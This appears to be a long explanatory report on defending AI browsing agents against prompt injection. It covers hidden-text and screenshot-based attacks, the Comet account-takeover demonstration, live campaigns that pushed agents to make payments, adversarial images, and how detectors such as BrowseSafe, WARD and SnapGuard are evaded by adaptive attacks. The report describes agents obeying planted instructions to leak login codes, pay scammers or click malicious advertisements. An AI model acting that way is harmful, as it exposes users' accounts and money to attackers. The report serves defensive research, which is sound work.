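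Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that a judge had removed some claims but allowed those about iPhones and iPads to proceed. The August ruling depended on the evidence then available about how Comet worked, so the mobile version could lead to a different result.

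Amazon has blocked another agent, Meta's Muse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Meta had refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use stored passwords without seeing them. Users who sent Muse to shop on Amazon in September got a notice that the agent was unauthorised.

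### Copyright claims over bot walls

Two other cases test whether getting past a bot-blocking system can break copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted work. Google sued SerpApi, which scrapes Google's search results, under the act for evading a protection system called SearchGuard.

A judge dismissed Google's claims in July 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms* explains that the law protects such a system only if it operates with the copyright owner's authority. Google had not shown that the owners of the material in its results had given that authority. Google amended its complaint, but the judge dismissed it again in November and gave Google until the end of the month to try once more. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle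 Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026) notes that the judge did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful.

Reddit has done better with a related claim. It accuses Perplexity and three scraping companies, including SerpApi, of taking Reddit posts from Google's results to get around the restrictions in Reddit's robots.txt file. According to Punto Informatico's *Reddit contro Perplexity e SerpApi, la causa può proseguire*, the judge dismissed the claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment, but let Reddit pursue the claim that the companies conspired to bypass SearchGuard. Unlike Google, Reddit pointed to a licence that expressly prohibited some uses of its data.

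Reddit says that it supports responsible access but opposes companies that evade its protections and profit from its users' conversations. Perplexity replies that Reddit is trying to use a security tool it didn't build to control public pages it doesn't own. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects to both lawsuits because he thinks they put toll booths on the open web, and adds that Google built its own business on scraping. In December, the judge also refused to drop Oxylabs, another of the scraping companies, from Reddit's lawsuit. *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Oxylabs' legitimate services and its base in Lithuania were not enough to excuse it.

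These cases are all at an early stage, and other countries have different laws. For now, a developer can avoid most of the risk by using official data services where they exist, obeying robots.txt, identifying the agent and keeping its requests infrequent. When a bot wall blocks the agent, it should stop and tell the user, who can open the page themselves or choose another site.

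## Removing text that people cannot see

A screenshot leaves out hidden text, but most agents also read the page's code or its accessibility tree, where an attacker can hide instructions from visitors. A developer can remove hidden text before the model reads the page, run a detector for instructions aimed at the agent, or do both.

### How text stays out of sight

A web page's style rules control how the browser displays its text. A rule can hide text by shrinking it to nothing, making it transparent, giving it the same colour as the background or placing it thousands of pixels to the left of the window. The hidden text remains in the DOM, so a harness that copies text from there passes it to the model along with the content the user wanted.

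Other parts of a page are not meant to be displayed. Programmers leave comments in the code for one another. Images have written descriptions and buttons have accessibility labels, both mainly for blind visitors. Many pages include structured data for search engines.

Switching from HTML to the accessibility tree blocks only some of these routes. Browsers leave out comments and anything the page doesn't render, such as a closed menu. But they normally keep transparent and off-screen text, because web designers use it to give blind visitors extra explanations. They also keep image descriptions and button labels.

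An attacker can use several methods at once. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found 24 injection attempts on one page, a scam advertisement for "military glasses". They were apparently aimed at AI systems that approve advertisements. If a filter removed 23 of them, the last could still reach the model. One script waited before adding its text, so a scan of the code that the server first sent would miss it.

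### The Comet demonstration

In the best-known demonstration, *Agentic Browser Security* (August 2025), Chaikin and Sahib showed that a Reddit comment could take control of Perplexity's Comet browser. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. The comment hid instructions behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. When a user opened the post and pressed Comet's button for summarising the page, Comet sent part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the model followed the hidden instructions.

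The user did nothing more after pressing the button. The agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address. It then asked Perplexity to send a one-time login code to that address and read the code in Gmail, where the user was already logged in. Finally, it posted both as a reply on Reddit, which gave the attacker enough to take over the account.

Brave reported the problem on 25 July. Perplexity released a fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete. A second fix seemed to work on 13 August. Chaikin and Sahib published their account on 20 August and later added a note that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack. In October, ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) reported that hidden prompts could still manipulate Comet.

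Perplexity knew about the general risk before it launched Comet. According to *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), Trail of Bits carried out the Gmail attacks mentioned earlier during an April 2025 audit that Perplexity commissioned. Perplexity says it closed those gaps before launch, but the later findings suggest that it had blocked particular attacks without removing the underlying weakness.

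Brave does not explain how the August fix worked. Later in 2025, Perplexity released BrowseSafe, a detector that scans a page's raw content before the agent can use it. According to TechDefused's *perplexity launches browsesafe benchmark for safer ai browsing*, Perplexity combines it with limited default permissions and asks the user to confirm sensitive actions. Evoke Security (2025) adds that Comet notifies the user when it detects something suspicious.

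### Attempts on the public web

To find out whether real attackers use these methods, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Google used software to find phrases typical of prompt injection and Gemini to judge whether each one was out of place on its page, and then people checked the results. The first searches mostly turned up harmless material, such as articles about prompt injection.

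Most of the injections that remained were pranks, advice on how to summarise a site, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents out. One site sent agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number tried to steal data, and others tried to delete files from the user's computer. Google considered these attempts crude and saw few signs of the more advanced methods that researchers had published.

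The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The archive also leaves out most social media, where an attacker can post without owning a site, and a search for known phrases misses unusual wording.

Unit 42 describes twelve cases from its monitoring. One page was designed to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal, and another to make it buy running shoes. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was only to make an AI system produce irrelevant output. In 37.8% of cases, the instruction was ordinary visible text, sometimes in a footer that few visitors read.

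In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* documented two live campaigns. In the first, attackers used fake documentation for a programming library, with hidden text and structured data, to claim that the agent had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. Zscaler tested 26 models in an isolated environment with a payment tool, no spending limit and no real money. Four paid, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

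The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text described the fake as the official site. No model accepted the fake when it could also see the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it had other sources to compare, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it had only the fake page. This agrees with CredLeakBench, where agents made far fewer mistakes once they had the official address.

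These were attempts, and there is much less evidence that they caused harm. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states in an AI-generated summary that the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler shows only payments made in its own test. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site demanded, so those payments may have come from earlier scams. The site also asked human visitors to pay, so even a payment of the right size would not prove that an agent had made it.

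Unit 42 and Zscaler both list the running-shoe site, so adding their cases together would count it twice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers ten injections that Forcepoint found, with aims that included fraud and data destruction. Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains, which suggests organised tools. But Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

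Google, Unit 42 and Zscaler do not identify any user whose agent lost money or data to one of these pages. The attacks may rarely work, or victims may not connect a loss with text they never saw.

### Comparing the code with the picture

Tejpal's earlier Manifund proposal described a service that would remove hidden text before it reaches the agent. The service would open the page in a headless browser, take a screenshot and extract the text from the DOM. A vision model would then compare the screenshot with the extracted text and return a cleaned version. Tejpal expected each check to take a few seconds, and he published no test results.

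A filter of this kind waits for the page to finish loading, then works out which text a visitor could see. The browser can report each element's size, colour, transparency and position, and whether something else covers it. Text further down the page counts as visible because a visitor can scroll to it, so the filter has to examine the whole page.

As a second check, software reads the words in the screenshot and looks for each piece of DOM text among them. This can expose text that seems visible from its style rules but that the browser never drew legibly. However, the filter may remove a small price as hidden because the software misread it, and it will keep text too faint for a person to read if the software can read it.

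The filter can then drop the unmatched text or flag it. Dropping it is safer for the agent, because flagged text still reaches the model, which may follow it despite the warning. A flag in a log helps a person investigate the site.

Tejpal's design has some avoidable weaknesses. The vision model has to read the hidden text to compare it, so an instruction there could influence the check. Ordinary code could make most of the comparison without that risk. His service also opens the page separately from the agent, so cloaking could defeat it. It blocks media files and fonts to save bandwidth, which may change the layout and removes any text inside images from the screenshot.

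A developer can avoid the last two problems by running the filter in the agent's own browser, on the copy of the page that the model will receive. The filter should edit only that copy, because many forms contain hidden fields with security tokens, and removing those fields from the live page would stop the forms from working.

### What a filter removes from a small page

Suppose that the shop with the copper kettle has this page. The bracketed words stand for instructions that an attacker has added:

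```
<nav hidden>Delivery | Returns | Contact</nav>
<img src="kettle.jpg" alt="Copper kettle with wooden handle">
<p>Copper kettle £64.00</p>
<button aria-label="Add to basket">(basket icon)</button>
<p style="position:absolute; left:-9999px">[instruction A]</p>
<!-- [instruction B] -->
<p>Review: "Boils quickly. [instruction C]"</p>
```

A strict filter, which keeps only the text on display, would have these effects:

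| Part of the page | What a visitor sees | Filter's action | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed menu | Nothing until it opens | Removes it | Cannot find the returns policy |
| Image description | A photograph | Removes it | Does not learn about the handle, unless it also gets the picture |
| Name and price | "Copper kettle £64.00" | Keeps it | Can report the price |
| Button label | A basket icon | Removes it | May not know what the button does |
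| Instruction A | Nothing | Removes it | Never reads the instruction |
| Instruction B | Nothing | Removes it | Never reads the instruction |
| Review with instruction C | The whole review | Keeps it | Reads the instruction |

The agent can recover the menu by opening it, since the filter will keep the text once it is visible. A strict filter would also remove text hidden by Reddit's spoiler tags. This would have removed the comment in the Comet demonstration, along with every harmless spoiler on the page. If the agent then clicked to reveal the spoilers, the instruction in the comment would return with them.

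Button labels need an exception. The filter could keep labels of a few words, such as "Add to basket", and flag longer ones, because a short label leaves an attacker little room for a detailed instruction. An attacker can still use a short label to misrepresent what a button does.

Structured data is also worth handling separately, because attackers used it to demand a payment in the fake documentation from the first campaign Zscaler described. Ordinary code can extract the price and currency and leave out the descriptions, so the model never reads the free text.

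### Detectors that read a page's text

A text detector classifies text by its purpose, whether or not a visitor can see it. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) describe how they built Perplexity's detector and a set of 14,719 test pages. They studied 100,000 anonymised outputs from a working browser agent to learn what real pages look like, then wrapped text from real websites in eight styles of HTML.

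Both the harmless and the malicious pages contained distractors, such as code comments, hidden form fields and text for screen readers. Without them, a detector could have scored well by treating every hidden element as an attack. For the malicious pages, the researchers either put an instruction in a hidden element or had a language model rewrite visible text to include one. The set covers eleven types of attack, from blunt commands to requests that resemble a company's normal procedure.

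BrowseSafe is a version of the open model Qwen3, trained on 11,039 of the pages and tested on the other 3,680. It divides a long page into chunks and checks them in parallel while the agent's model plans its next step. If any chunk looks malicious, the harness replaces the whole page with a notice, so that the agent can change course and tell the user. The notice leaves out the attack's wording because the agent might follow it while explaining the danger.

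The table compares BrowseSafe with three of the other detectors in the paper. The false-alarm rates follow from the paper's other scores.

| Detector | Malicious pages caught | Harmless pages flagged | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 84.1% | about 1.7% | under 1 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, largest reasoning budget | 80.1% | about 5.5% | 23 to 36 s |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 79.2% | about 5.8% | about 2 s |
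| PromptGuard-2, larger version | 22.1% | under 1% | 0.19 s |

Zhang and colleagues state that they set BrowseSafe for a false-alarm rate of 1%, but their results imply a slightly higher rate. Sonnet refused to give a verdict on 669 pages, and the researchers counted those refusals as alarms. BrowseSafe also had the advantage of having trained on pages from the same set. The researchers acknowledge that most of the other models would match or beat it after the same training, and newer general models may do better without any.

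PromptGuard-2 is small enough to run on an ordinary processor, but it missed nearly four in five attacks. *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) had also found that specialised guard models failed and that powerful general models worked better, though the models it tested are now old.

As with phishing detectors, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If one page in a thousand contained an injection, BrowseSafe would raise about 20 false alarms for each correct one. Long pages could have a higher false alarm rate, because a single suspicious chunk blocks the whole page. An attacker could also post one obvious injection under a rival's product to stop protected agents from reading that page.

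### Which attacks the detectors miss

BrowseSafe missed about 16% of the malicious test pages, and it did worse on attacks unlike those in its training. Zhang and colleagues measured this by leaving one kind of page out of training and then testing on it. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The normal score was 0.905. It rose to 0.935 on unfamiliar websites, but fell to 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack and to 0.788 on attacks in unfamiliar parts of the page.

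The paper also reports the average accuracy of more than 20 detectors on different attacks, giving equal weight to malicious and harmless pages. Accuracy was 84.9% for explicit commands and 74.6% for instructions disguised as ordinary content. Attacks in languages other than English were the hardest type to detect, at 76.0%. The detectors were better at finding instructions in hidden elements than in rewritten visible text. Because these figures are averages, BrowseSafe's own weak points may differ.

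Nearly all the attacks in the set try to send data out, so the scores are weaker evidence about attacks that try to make the agent buy something. BrowseSafe does not examine images.

A later outside test, *Red Teaming BrowseSafe* (Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa, 2025), found a larger gap. The researchers put attacks inside HTML and used software to disguise them in many ways. BrowseSafe marked 36% of the attempts as safe, and it did worst when instructions were encoded so that they no longer looked like ordinary text. The researchers work for Lasso, which sells competing protection. They also tested the detector without an agent behind it, so some encoded instructions that got past it might have failed in practice because an agent would not have decoded and followed them. The test used a fixed set of disguises rather than an attacker who revised each failed attempt.

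A developer who uses both defences should run the detector first. In BrowseSafe's documentation, Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the detector the full HTML, because it may perform worse on extracted text. The harness can then remove hidden text from the pages that pass. This would stop some encoded instructions that the detector missed, if the attacker had hidden them.

### Why an instruction in a review survives

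The filter works correctly when it keeps instruction C on the kettle page, because the instruction is part of a review that shoppers are supposed to see. An attacker can plant it by posting a review, without controlling the shop or knowing any HTML. A filter that removed all hidden text would have left in place the 37.8% of injections that Unit 42 found in plain view.

A text detector might still catch the review, but malicious visible instructions are hard to distinguish from normal content because web pages are full of legitimate ones, such as "enter your code at checkout" or "email us a copy of your receipt". The receipt request is reasonable from the shop but suspicious in a review that gives a stranger's address. The wording may be identical, so the detector would need information about who wrote it, which the text sent to the model often doesn't include.

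Some legitimate pages contain messages to AI agents. Unit 42 opens its article with a note asking agents to treat the examples as educational and not to follow them. A detector that flagged every message to an agent would block that article, but if it trusted such notes, attackers could easily use them to disguise malicious instructions.

The harness can reduce exposure by sending only the parts of a page that the task requires. To report the kettle's price, the agent needs the product's name and price but none of the reviews. If the user asks what other buyers thought of the kettle, the harness has to send the reviews, which include instruction C.

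## Deceptive instructions that appear in the screenshot

A text filter works on the DOM, so it cannot find words inside a picture, but an agent can read them in a screenshot. Visual prompt injection is security researchers' term for an attack that reaches the model through the screenshot. The attacker may be an advertiser who supplies a banner or a marketplace seller who uploads a product photo.

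### Pop-ups and advertisements

*AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker could achieve by buying an advertisement. The attacker could supply only text, a picture and a link, and knew nothing about the agent or the user's task. The advertisement presented a click as necessary for the agent to continue. The researchers counted the click itself as a success, because it opens a page that the attacker controls.

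On 26 web tasks, agents that received only screenshots clicked on the deceptive content in 94.9% of runs with GPT-4o and 35.9% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate computers, did so in 24.4% of runs. All three models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

The click rate depended heavily on the reason given for clicking. In another experiment, where the agents also received the accessibility tree, GPT-4o clicked this advertisement in 93.5% of runs. It clicked a fake virus warning in 20.8%, and never clicked an ordinary coffee advertisement or a blunt command to abandon its task. The advertisement worked because clicking it looked necessary, as with the login pop-ups in LoginTrap. Shrinking the pop-up from 8% of the screen to 4% also reduced GPT-4o's click rate from 94.0% to 38.0%.

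Clicking the advertisement rarely stopped the agent from finishing its task. GPT-4o completed 45.8% of tasks with the advertisement on the page and 44.9% without it. A user could therefore receive a correct answer and never learn that the agent had opened the attacker's page. Wang and colleagues inserted the advertisements with their own software, so they did not test whether an advertising network would approve them.

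### Text that people cannot read

Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in a page by writing them in faint blue on a yellow background (*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*). Comet extracted the words from the screenshot, possibly with text-recognition software, and its model followed them, as it had followed the hidden Reddit comment.

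Chaikin and Sahib reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October. They gave no success rate, and the attack required the user to take a screenshot. An agent that takes its own screenshot at every step would give an attacker more chances.

Text can also appear only when software shrinks the picture for the model. Suppose a program reduces a picture to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from each block of 16. An attacker who changes only the kept pixels, about 6% of the total, can make the small version show an instruction while the original looks almost normal. Other programs blend the 16 pixels but give some more weight, so the attacker changes those.

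Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated this on several products, including Google's Gemini web interface and Google Assistant on an Android phone. In Gemini's command-line tool, an uploaded image caused the agent to email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool was configured to approve every action without asking the user.

These were also demonstrations without a success rate, and none involved a browsing agent's screenshot of a web page. Attacking through a screenshot would probably be harder, because the browser may resize the attacker's picture before the harness shrinks the whole screenshot. The attacker also has to know the shrinking method, which Trail of Bits had to work out separately for each product.

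Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of images instead of shrinking them, or showing the user the exact picture that the model receives. A web agent's harness should give a detector that same picture, since a scan of the full-size screenshot could miss text that appears only after shrinking. The company most strongly recommends requiring the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action, a safeguard that does not depend on detecting the text.

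### Images without readable instructions

An image can also steer a model without containing any words. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) created such images for an area of about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of the screenshot, and left the rest of the page unchanged. The area could be an advertisement or a seller's product photo.

The attack program starts with an ordinary picture and calculates which small changes would make the model more likely to choose the attacker's action. It applies them and repeats the process about 5,000 times. An image generator keeps the result looking natural, and a further adjustment changes only the darkest 30% of pixels, where people are less likely to notice. Producing one image takes about an hour.

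The researchers tested the images on 163 tasks from real websites, using SeeAct, an agent that first describes its next action in words and then selects the matching element. Across four open models, SeeAct described the attacker's action in 95.0% to 98.3% of cases and selected the attacker's element in 70.2% to 97.2%. An agent in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, chose the attacker's action in 98.5% of cases. When the same area contained the request as plain text, the attack succeeded in only 16.0% to 30.7% of cases.

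The calculation requires full access to the model, which an attacker has for open models but not for closed commercial ones. Dai and colleagues also optimised each image for a known screenshot and task. A real advertiser would usually have to guess what the user wanted, so the attack might work less often.

In one study, 30 participants compared a MIRAGE page with a page carrying another attack and picked the one that looked malicious. They picked MIRAGE in 22 of 300 comparisons according to the detailed results, although the paper's text gives a total of eight. The study shows that MIRAGE is less conspicuous than the other attacks, but it doesn't show that people would consider its images normal.

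### Detectors, action guards and warnings

The three main defenses against these attacks are scanning the screenshot, checking each action before the browser performs it, and warning the agent in its instructions.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed WARD, a small detector that reads the screenshot, the HTML and the user's request. They first trained it on about 177,000 examples, roughly half of them harmless. They then added attacks aimed at the detector itself, since it reads the same page as the agent. Finally, they had another model repeatedly rewrite attacks until some got past WARD, and trained WARD on those.

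The second stage kept the larger version's catch rate on one test set at 100% when a forged "harmless" verdict appeared in both the HTML and the screenshot. Without that stage, the rate fell to 17.3%.

In the researchers' main test, the larger version of WARD caught 99.7% of attacks. It flagged about 0.25% of steps in 802 ordinary tasks. When an attacker could revise each attack up to ten times, at least one version of the attack got past WARD in 3% to 6% of cases. BrowseSafe, Perplexity's text detector, caught 84.1% of attacks in Perplexity's own test but only 19.4% in the WARD researchers' main test, partly because some of the attacks there appeared only in the screenshot.

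Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, wanted a detector that could work from the screenshot without a large model. SnapGuard's first check measures how much the sharpness of detail varies across the picture:

```
score = average of g² − (average of g)²
```

Here g is the size of the brightness change at each pixel. A busy page mixes sharp letters, photographs and blank areas, so its score is high. Du and colleagues observed that malicious images tend to be smoother, and SnapGuard flags any screenshot that scores below 4,450. Two harmless examples in the paper score about 17,000, and two malicious ones score 457 and 2,672.

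The second check uses text-recognition software to look for phrases that request clicks, passwords or a change of task. The software reads the screenshot twice, once with near-white areas inverted to bring out faint text. The inversion might not help with text on a strongly coloured background, such as the yellow one in the Comet demonstration.

SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks and flagged 9% of harmless images, taking 1.81 seconds per image. GPT-4o, when asked directly, caught 55% and flagged no harmless images, but took 14.5 seconds. SnapGuard caught about 80% of the attacks in several categories but only 13% of screenshots containing subtly altered product images.

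Those results came from data in WAInjectBench, a comparison of prompt-injection detectors. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports WAInjectBench's finding that some detectors recognise explicit instructions or visible distortions, but mostly fail when the attack has no explicit instruction or the changes are too small to see.

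An action guard can block an attack without recognising it. DeAction, for example, gives a model the user's task, the current screenshot, a summary of earlier steps and the agent's proposed action. If the action does not serve the task, DeAction blocks it and tells the agent why. This could stop a click on an irrelevant advertisement even if the advertisement looked harmless. But many legitimate steps, such as accepting cookies, are not part of the user's request either.

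Warnings are the easiest defence to add, because the developer only has to write text into the agent's instructions. In the AdInject experiments, general warnings about distractions or advertisements left GPT-4o's click rate above 92%. A warning that named the exact button reduced it to 56.9% when placed beside the user's task, but only to 89.4% when placed in the general instructions. In ScamWorld, a one-sentence warning nearly eliminated deceptions, but that test used newer models and counted completed harmful steps, such as payments, instead of clicks. In-context defence, a more elaborate warning, gives the agent worked examples of how to reason about a suspicious page before acting.

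### Ordinary pop-ups with concealed destinations

Many earlier tests used pop-ups that openly stated the harmful request. Zhang and colleagues built a harder test, called AdaptiveVPI, in which the pop-ups look ordinary but the button leads somewhere harmful, and the screenshot does not show where.

The test covers ten websites, including Walmart, Booking and the BBC, with one task for each, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television. The six pop-ups include requests to prove that the visitor is human, sign in again or allow notifications. Each pop-up can lead to a file download, a fake sign-in page or a page that asks for permission. Ten websites, six pop-ups and three outcomes make 180 pages for each type of agent.

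A computer-use agent receives only the screenshot and replies with coordinates. A browser-use agent also receives a numbered list of the page's buttons, links and fields. Both used the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B and attempted every page three times, for 540 runs each. The researchers measured how far the attack progressed:

| Measure | What the agent did | Browser-use agent, no defence | Computer-use agent, no defence |
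|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Reached the attacker's page | 100.0% | 93.3% |
| Engagement | Clicked, typed or otherwise interacted there | 84.7% | 93.3% |
| Compromise | Typed into the sign-in form, granted permission or requested the file | 89.3% | 92.0% |

Compromise can be higher than engagement because it counts downloads, which start with the first click and need no second page. If a defence raised an alarm or blocked an action, only compromises before that point counted.

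In the adaptive version, a language model revised each pop-up to get past a particular defence. It had information on how the defence worked, but no access to the defence's code or internal values. It could change the title, text, button label and background, but not the user's task or the button's destination. After each attempt, it received feedback on how far the agent had gone and how the defence had responded. It had up to ten rounds, including the original page. The researchers then ran the final page three more times.

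The table gives the compromise rates for five of the defences:

| Defence | Browser-use, original pages | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, original pages | Computer-use, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD, larger version | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Warning about pop-ups | 91.9% | 94.8% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
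| In-context defence | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Against adaptive attacks, the average compromise rate was 91.99% across 11 defences for the browser-use agent and 91.87% across 10 defences for the computer-use agent. On the original pages, the averages come to about 81% and 78%, respectively.

The average compromise rates under adaptive attack are close to the undefended rates, partly because revision also made the pop-ups more persuasive to the agent. Three simple detectors from WAInjectBench raised no alarms on the original pages, so their results show roughly what the revised attacks achieve when nothing stops them. With these detectors, compromise rates rose to between 94% and 97%. The rates for SnapGuard and DeAction were lower, so they still prevented some attacks, though far too few to rely on.

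WARD's result differs most sharply from its developers' own tests. WARD stopped every compromise when Zhang and colleagues tried it on older pop-ups with explicit instructions, so the set-up does not explain the difference. It had apparently learned to recognise malicious wording, which a request to sign in again does not contain.

DeAction blocked many clicks on the notification and browser-extension pop-ups because those clicks were unrelated to the task. But it also raised alarms on clean pages or pages with an ordinary cookie banner, in 43 of 60 runs with the browser-use agent and 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent. These tests used Qwen3-VL-8B instead of DeAction's original model, so the usual version might do better.

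An attacker may not need access to the victim's agent. Pages that had compromised Qwen in at least two of three runs also compromised agents using two other open models, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B. With the same defences in place, the attacks succeeded in more than 80% of runs in every combination.

### Why SnapGuard's first result misled

On the original pages, SnapGuard reduced compromises of the browser-use agent from 89.3% to 15.9%, but nearly all its alarms came from the check for smooth images. The browser-use screenshots had plain borders, where the brightness does not change from one pixel to the next, and these borders, rather than the deception, pushed most attack pages below SnapGuard's threshold.

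The detector raised no alarms on the clean pages and cookie banners, so a developer who checked only how many attacks it caught and how many false alarms it raised would have had no reason to doubt it. But an attacker can change how smooth a page looks without changing what the page does. For example, the adaptive attacker could stop dimming the website behind the pop-up or put a detailed picture behind the sign-in form. Against this attacker, the compromise rate rose to 80.6%.

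The computer-use results had a similar explanation. On the original pages, the agent reached the attacker's sign-in or permission page in 76.7% of runs but never interacted with it, because those pages were nearly empty and SnapGuard flagged them. The only compromises were downloads, which occurred in about 73% of the download runs. After the pages were revised, the agent interacted with the attacker's page in 83.3% of runs.

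### What the test leaves open

The exact rates may not apply to the agents that most people use. Zhang and colleagues tested three fairly small open models and no frontier agents, such as those using the latest models from OpenAI or Anthropic. A stronger model might dismiss the pop-ups more often, but an attacker might also use one to write more persuasive pop-ups.

The mock sites probably made the attack easier. Each showed a pop-up with only one button over a static image of the website, so an agent that declined to click had little else to do. A real site might let the agent close the pop-up and continue.

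The researchers also tested the detectors and DeAction on recordings of undefended runs, ending each run at the first alarm. This method is reasonable for a tool that only stops the agent, but it leaves out DeAction's explanations, which might have helped the agent choose a better action. It also cannot show whether the agent would have finished its task.

Some compromises might have caused no harm in practice. Any text typed into the sign-in form counted as a compromise, even if it was not a working password, and a requested file might never have run. But ten rounds is a small number, so a patient attacker could succeed more often than these rates suggest.

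### Two identical buttons

Zhang and colleagues then retrained the larger version of WARD on their attack pages. Compromises fell to zero for both types of agent, but the detector also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent, up from 1.1% for both. On harmless pop-ups from an older test, the rates were 45.6% and 42.1%. Because pop-ups are so common, an agent with this detector would stop very often for harmless ones.

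The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it seems to come from the same fixed pages used for training, not from new attacks revised to get past the retrained detector. WARD may have learned to distrust pop-ups in general.

There is a limit that no amount of training can remove. Suppose that the invented kettle shop has a sign-in button, and an attacker's advertisement copies it exactly:

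```
<a href="https://kettles.example/login">Sign in</a>
<a href="https://kettles-login.invalid/">Sign in</a>
```

If a harmful page and a harmless page produce the same screenshot, a detector that receives only the screenshot must either flag both, which raises a false alarm on the harmless page, or pass both, which misses the harmful one. If it flags such screenshots at random, it catches harmful pages and wrongly flags harmless ones at the same rate, for example 40% of each.

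AdaptiveVPI did not test this exact case, because its harmless pop-ups were worded differently from the malicious ones. The retrained detector raised many false alarms even with some clues in the text, and it would do worse on pages without them.

The harness can distinguish the two buttons with the address check described earlier, which uses the destination in the DOM. When a computer-use agent replies with coordinates, the harness must first query the browser for the element at that point.

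The address check does not help when the attacker wants the agent to press one of the site's own buttons. A MIRAGE image could lead an agent to press a shop's real "Add to cart" button for a product the user never asked for. The button's destination is genuine, so the check would allow the click.

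## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Some hostile page will eventually pass every check, so a developer also has to limit what a misled agent can do. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the best-reviewed kettle in a shop at kettles.example. The user's email is open in another tab of the same browser, at mail.example, and the newest message contains a login code. One of the reviews contains an instruction to fetch that code and send it to the reviewer, and the agent obeys.

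*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026) divides an agentic browser into four trust zones: the websites, the agent's conversation and memory, the outside servers that run its model, and the rest of the internet. In the kettle example, the instruction enters the conversation from the shop's site, and the code then enters it from the email site. The model's servers receive both before the code reaches the attacker. A developer can try to block this path at several points.

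### A browser without the user's accounts

The simplest measure is to give the agent its own browser profile, with no logins, saved passwords or payment details. The agent still reads the review and tries to open the inbox, but mail.example shows a login page because the browser has no session token to send. The attacker can still distort the recommendation, or get the agent to disclose something from the user's request, such as a home address.

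Agentic browsers, by contrast, usually start with access to the user's logged-in sessions. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven of them at the University of Washington and found that all could read pages as the logged-in user sees them. In ChatGPT Atlas, the agent mode could do so only after the user switched to a "logged in" setting, which then stayed on.

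A separate profile protects less if the agent keeps the same memory. Near the end of the tests, the researchers asked Comet which animals an invented person liked, and it listed seven that it had collected from earlier conversations and pages. An agent that summarised the inbox yesterday may still hold private details when it reads the review today. The separate profile needs its own chat history and should not contain an unlocked password manager.

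Withholding logins restricts some tasks more than others. It makes little difference for the kettle, because the agent can return a link and the user can buy the kettle in their usual browser. But an agent without logins cannot check an order or answer a message, so this measure is useless for an agent whose job is to manage email.

### A disposable machine for downloads

Suppose the review instead leads the agent to download a "full test report" that is actually malware. On the user's own computer, that file could reach documents and other programs. To limit the damage, a developer can run the agent's browser in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine holds none of the user's documents, and the developer can delete it after each task.

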